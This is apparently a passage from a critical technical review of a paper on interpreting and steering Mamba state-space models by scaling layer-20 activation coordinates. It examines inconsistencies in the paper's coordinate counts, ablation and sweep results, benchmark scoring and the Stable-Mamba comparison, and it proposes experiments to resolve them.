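Scaling the time step shortens the layer's memory, while scaling the output increases the memory's contribution without changing the memory itself. Scaling the stored state compounds at every token, much as scaling a transformer's residual stream compounds at every layer.

### From 24 layers to 590 coordinates

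Mohan and colleagues developed the method on Mamba-130M, a model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, numbered from 0. To choose a layer, they used stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into components that are each needed on only some inputs. They then used entropy to measure how spread out the use of these components was in each layer. The entropy was about 1.04 in layers 0 to 18, peaked at 1.21 in layer 20, and fell sharply in layer 21. They took the peak as a sign of a bottleneck, where too much information passes through too few parts.

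High entropy normally means that many parts contribute, which is the opposite of a bottleneck. Mohan and colleagues' conference slides use this interpretation ("Low entropy = bottleneck") but present the entropy peak at layer 20 as the bottleneck. Layer 20 does differ from its neighbours on two other measurements. Its gradient sensitivity was 0.072, compared with about 0.8 in the layers on either side, and the KL divergence after ablation was 813, compared with 1.0 for each neighbour. None of these measurements establishes that the layer restricts the flow of information. Mohan and colleagues found a similar layer at 83% to 90% of the depth in five sizes of Mamba, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

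The next step looks for "delta-sensitive subspaces" in layer 20. In practice, each of these is a single coordinate, numbered from 0 to 767. Mohan and colleagues first work out how strongly each token influences the others through the recurrent state. This gives every token a weight ωₜ, and they compute the weighted sum

Σ ωₜhₜ

where hₜ is now the layer's whole activation vector at token t. A coordinate counts as delta-sensitive if its variance exceeds 0.01. Despite the name, this step never changes Δ to see what happens. It ranks coordinates by how much they vary, which says little about their causal effect, and it is a loose filter: 668 of the 768 coordinates pass.

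Mohan and colleagues then tested each of the 668 coordinates causally by setting it to zero on its own and measuring how often the model still predicted the next token correctly on The Pile, a large collection of text. They sorted the coordinates by this accuracy.

| Accuracy when they removed the coordinate | Stated number of coordinates | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 10% | 27 | 5 |
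| Fell by 5% to 10% | 82 | 5 |
| Fell by 2% to 5% | 326 | 5 |
| Changed by less than 2% | 155 | 2 |
| Rose by more than 2% | 78 | 1 (unchanged) |

The method multiplies 435 coordinates by 5 and 155 by 2. Testing every coordinate this way takes only 669 runs per batch of text, which is easy with such a small model. Leaving out the 78 coordinates whose removal helped is also sensible.

### Setting the factors

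To choose the factors, Mohan and colleagues tried 17 values from 0.1 to 100, again measuring next-token accuracy on The Pile. Without steering, accuracy was 47.0%.

| Factor | Accuracy | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% | 7 | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.0% | 10 | 47.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 20 | 41.6% |
| 3 | 46.0% | 30 | 37.0% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 50 | 31.6% |
| 5 | 48.5% | 100 | 28.7% |

The coordinates whose removal did the most harm were scaled by 5, the best value in the sweep, and the near-neutral ones by 2, the second best, "to prevent overfitting". If removing a coordinate makes no difference, there is little reason to amplify it. A factor of 2 limits the damage from a bad choice more than 5 does, but a factor of 1 would be safer still. The sweep compares single factors, so it also doesn't show that 5 and 2 together work better than 5 and 1, or than 5 everywhere.

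Mohan and colleagues chose the coordinates and factors on The Pile, then used the same settings on every benchmark. The benchmark scores are therefore much less likely to reflect lucky tuning than if they had chosen a separate factor for each benchmark. For other models, they found the layer that seemed to play the same role, identified its delta-sensitive coordinates and transferred the steering settings.

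### The reported gains

The main result of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* is an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, which cover recall, instruction following, long contexts, reasoning and question answering. The conference's abstract for the paper gives the same figure for five models. Adding two models would probably change an average reported to two decimal places, so one of the counts is probably wrong.

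The slides describe the 8.27% as a gain in next-token prediction accuracy, which most of these benchmarks don't normally measure. On IFEval, for example, a model could become better at predicting the next token of a text about instructions without following instructions any better.

For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement, on IFEval, of 17.5%. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, but both figures could be right if one is a relative change and the other is in percentage points, since a rise from 55.0% to 72.5% is 17.5 points but 32% in relative terms. The slides offer another explanation, describing the 23% as an average that excludes cases near the top or bottom of the scale. Neither explanation makes clear how large a typical gain was.

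Steering also raised Mamba-130M's average on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, from 72.57 to 78.33, with smaller gains in the 1.4-billion- and 2.8-billion-parameter versions. Latency and peak memory rose only slightly, from 0.709 to 0.713 seconds and from 1.67 to 1.72 gigabytes.

### How many coordinates, and where?

The published lists of coordinates do not match the published counts. The group reported to have 27 coordinates has 127 in its list. With those extra hundred, the lists cover every coordinate from 0 to 767 exactly once. So either the lists are wrong, or the filter for delta-sensitivity removed nothing and the hook multiplies 535 coordinates by 5 instead of 435.

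The edit is much less selective than the word "subspace" suggests. It scales 590 of 768 coordinates (77%) by the stated counts, or 690 (90%) by the lists. If the coordinates are of similar size, the scaled vector has a cosine similarity with the original of about 0.89 under the stated counts and 0.93 under the lists, and is about four times as long in both cases. Much of the intervention could therefore amount to amplifying all of layer 20. The obvious comparison is to multiply the entire vector by about 4, which would need no ablations.

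It is also unclear which vector the hook changes. Mohan and colleagues describe a hook on a vector of d numbers at each token, with d = 768, inside layer 20's mixer (the block that contains the recurrent state). Their diagram instead marks dt_proj, the projection that computes the time step. But Mamba doubles the width inside each mixer, so dt_proj in Mamba-130M produces 1,536 numbers per token. A vector of 768 numbers is more likely to be the mixer's output. In that case, the hook changes how strongly layer 20 affects the three layers after it, but not how long layer 20 retains information. Printing the shape of the tensor that the hook receives would quickly settle this.

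### Removing the coordinates helps too

The most serious conflict is between the results of the two kinds of ablation. Removing the coordinates one at a time usually lowered accuracy, which is the reason for amplifying them. But when Mohan and colleagues removed the delta-sensitive coordinates together, accuracy on The Pile rose from 63.5% to 78.0%.

| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% |
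| Delta-sensitive coordinates in layer 20 | 78.0% |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 50.0% |
| High-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 42.0% |
| All of layer 18 | 56.5% |
| All of layer 19 | 33.0% |
| All of layer 20 | 77.0% |
| All of layer 21 | 32.0% |
| All of layer 22 | 8.0% |

Single and joint ablations often disagree when components interact. Suppose two coordinates push a logit by +5 and −5. Removing either one leaves an unbalanced push of 5, but removing both leaves the logit unchanged. Such cancellation could explain why joint removal does no harm, but it doesn't explain a gain of 14.5 points. It would also be a reason to avoid tiered factors, because multiplying one coordinate by 5 and the other by 2 would change the pushes to +25 and −10, which no longer cancel.

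Mohan and colleagues attribute the result to the bottleneck. They argue that layer 20 concentrates too much information in a few subspaces, amplifying those too strongly and suppressing the alternatives, so both steering and ablation can help. But this explanation fits almost any result. If the layer already amplifies these coordinates too much, multiplying them by 5 should make things worse. To predict a benefit from both s = 0 and s = 5, they need to explain why s = 1 is worse than either. Their explanation also gives no reason to prefer amplification. On these figures, deleting the coordinates works far better than amplifying them, which gained only 1.5 points in the sweep.

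The sweep makes the ablation result harder to believe. A factor of 0.1 removes 90% of each coordinate, which is close to deleting it, yet it lowered accuracy by 10 points, whereas the ablation raised it by 14.5. The two experiments may have scaled different coordinates. They evidently used different text or scoring, because the unsteered model scored 63.5% in one and 47.0% in the other, even though the measure and dataset were supposed to be the same.

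A large gain on ordinary text from deleting a layer is also surprising, because training could already have made that change. A small or unusual sample is a more likely explanation. Every accuracy in the ablation table is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 predictions. If that was the sample size, the 2% threshold for amplifying a coordinate equals four predictions. Noise alone would not produce 435 coordinates that hurt and only 78 that help, but it could easily put many coordinates in the wrong tier.

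### Is the best factor better than none?

The evidence for a factor of 5 is a lead of 1.5 points over the unsteered model, reported without error bars. Accuracy was 47.0% at s = 1 and 47.4% at s = 2, and it should change fairly smoothly in between, but at s = 1.5 it was 43.0%. Either something about that run was different, or the measurements can be off by several points, in which case a lead of 1.5 is very weak evidence that the scaling helps.

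The reported accuracies have one decimal place, which would fit a test of 1,000 predictions. With that many, luck alone can give the best of ten useless factors a lead of about 1.5 points, as in the earlier calculation of selection bias, and this sweep had 17 factors. The overall pattern across factors is more trustworthy. Factors from 2 to 10 leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and factors of 20 or more clearly damage the model. Mamba-130M may tolerate a tenfold change to so many coordinates of layer 20 because that layer contributes little to most predictions.

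### The control experiment on IFEval

Mohan and colleagues also applied the same scaling factors to other layers and other coordinates and measured next-token accuracy on IFEval. They report 72.5% accuracy without steering.

| What they scaled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 18 | 65.0% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 20 | 72.5% |
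| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 21 | 59.0% |
| Delta-sensitive coordinates, layer 22 | 61.0% |
| Random coordinates, layer 20 | 67.0% |
| High-variance coordinates, layer 20 | 33.5% |

Taken literally, this table shows that the chosen intervention had no effect on IFEval accuracy and that the alternatives lowered it. Mohan and colleagues also read it this way, writing that steering at layer 20 "preserves baseline IFEval accuracy". But they also report their largest gain, 17.5%, on IFEval.

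One possible explanation is that the baseline is mislabelled. If 72.5% is the steered score and the gain is 17.5 points, the unsteered model scored 55.0%. Scaling random coordinates would then have gained 12 points, over two thirds of the full effect, and scaling layer 19 would have gained 14. The careful selection would matter less than scaling something up near the end of the model. Alternatively, the table might use a weaker setting than the main experiment, and the main experiment would have raised accuracy to 90%. In that case, the controls would not apply to the result they are meant to support.

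The comparison between groups has problems under any of these interpretations. As the discussion of fair controls explained, scaling different groups by the same factor does not produce changes of the same size. Coordinates with high variance tend to be large, so multiplying them by 5 moves the activation further, which may be enough to explain the drop to 33.5%. The random group is also a weak contrast because, if it also contained 590 of the 768 coordinates, about 453 of them would belong to the steered set.

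### Long-context tests on short texts

State-space models attract interest partly because they can process very long texts with a reasonable amount of compute. *Mamba* reports improvements on real data up to a length of one million. Mohan and colleagues ran their three long-context benchmarks with inputs of 1,000, 256 and 100 tokens. An ordinary paragraph can exceed 100 tokens. The results may be evidence about recall over short distances, but they cannot show that steering fixes a weakness on long texts.

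The table gives some of the scores, along with those of Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model that Mohan and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Benchmark and task | Mamba-130M | Steered Mamba | Stable-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER: finding a hidden fact | 84.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| RULER: aggregation | 67.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |
| RULER: question answering | 66.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Long Range Arena: ListOps | 62.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 |
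| Long Range Arena: retrieval | 61.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Long Range Arena: Pathfinder | 60.0 | 74.0 | 95.0 |
| LongBench v2: accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LongBench v2: confidence | 22.0 | 36.6 | 38.4 |

The RULER gain comes from two of its three tasks, and both improved enough to be worth following up. LongBench v2 is much less informative. The unsteered model already answered every question correctly, which a model this small could hardly do on a demanding test of long documents. The reported average rises from 63.97 to 67.47 only because the steered model is more confident and slightly better calibrated. Both averages are also miscalculated. The five unsteered scores actually average 83.77, and the published figure results only if one of the 100% scores is entered as 1. The same error affects the steered average, so the 3.5-point difference is still correct.

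The Pathfinder results raise doubts about the scoring. The model must say whether a path connects two points, so guessing should give about 50%. Yet Mamba-2 scored 1%, another small Mamba model 4%, and GPT-2 100%. Scores near zero on a yes-or-no task usually mean the scoring program failed to read the answers or reversed them. A rise from 60% to 74% on the same task could reflect a change in the form of the answers rather than better recognition of paths.

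### What Stable-Mamba adds

Mohan and colleagues present Stable-Mamba as confirmation that the bottleneck at layer 20 limits Mamba's performance. If it does, a model built without that weakness should do better. Stable-Mamba averaged 81.67 on RULER and 68.00 on Long Range Arena, compared with 78.33 and 60.88 for steered Mamba. The entropy at layer 20 fell from 1.21 to 0.94.

But Stable-Mamba changes many things at once. It replaces one recurrent branch with three, whose initial decay values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98 give them memories of different lengths at the start. It also adds sparse attention, extra gates, adaptive compression, learned gradient scaling and adjustable residual connections. Mohan and colleagues list a benefit for each change but did not train versions that differ by one change at a time. Attention alone could account for much of any improvement, since it gives the model direct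 access to earlier tokens.

Stable-Mamba also does about 2.8 times as much computation per token, though latency rises by only 9% because the branches run in parallel. The slides list 256 extra parameters, which cannot be right, because the paper estimates 1.77 million parameters per layer for the three gates alone. A larger and more flexible model would often beat Mamba-130M whether or not layer 20 was a bottleneck.

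Stable-Mamba gives layers 19 to 21 more gates and a larger state than the other layers. This is nearly a test of the bottleneck idea, and the only thing missing is a comparison model with the same additions in different layers, such as 8 to 10. Clearly outperforming that model would support the idea, but it would not be evidence that multiplying coordinates by 5 helps, because Stable-Mamba does not do this.

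Das and Zhu offer a competing explanation in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*. They argue that the memory-decay values of state-space models collapse into a narrow range, so the models favour recent tokens and their hidden states become hard to tell apart in deeper layers. Their proposed fix, polarization, makes one dimension a perfect long-term memory and another a purely short-term one, while training sets the rest. Because polarization changes only one thing, a gain from it is much easier to interpret. Polarization also suggests that the benefit of Stable-Mamba's three branches, if they are what helps, may have nothing to do with layer 20 in particular.

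### Runs that would settle the doubts

Most of the open questions can be answered with only forward passes through a model with 130 million parameters. The first run should repeat the sweep with s = 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, using one fixed set of coordinates and one large sample of text that was not used to choose them. If a factor changes the correctness of 10% of a million predictions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03 percentage points, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related, so a true gain of 1.5 points would be easy to detect. The same run would show whether accuracy really falls at s = 0.1 and jumps at s = 0.

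Shuffling the factors would test whether the choice of coordinates matters. The hook would still multiply 435 coordinates by 5 and 155 by 2, but they would be chosen at random. If the real assignment beats nearly all of 100 shuffled ones, after matching the size of the change, the ablations identified useful coordinates. Otherwise, a single factor on the whole of layer 20 is probably enough. Comparing factors of 5 and 2 with 5 and 1, 5 and 5, and 2 and 5 would show whether the tiers help.

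Ablating 10, 50, 100 and 400 coordinates together, added in order of their individual effects, would show where ablation stops being harmful and becomes beneficial. If the effect changed gradually, that would suggest that the coordinates cancel each other out. If it changed suddenly or never became beneficial, that would suggest that the original figures came from different test sets or from a bug.

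The benchmarks also need their usual scoring. IFEval requires generating responses and checking whether they obey the instructions, and RULER requires inputs of many thousands of tokens. The unsteered model, a whole-layer factor and the shuffled factors all need to be tested on the same items. Only the Stable-Mamba part requires more training. The useful models to train are versions with each change on its own, a version with the extra capacity moved to earlier layers, and a plain Mamba enlarged to use the same computation.
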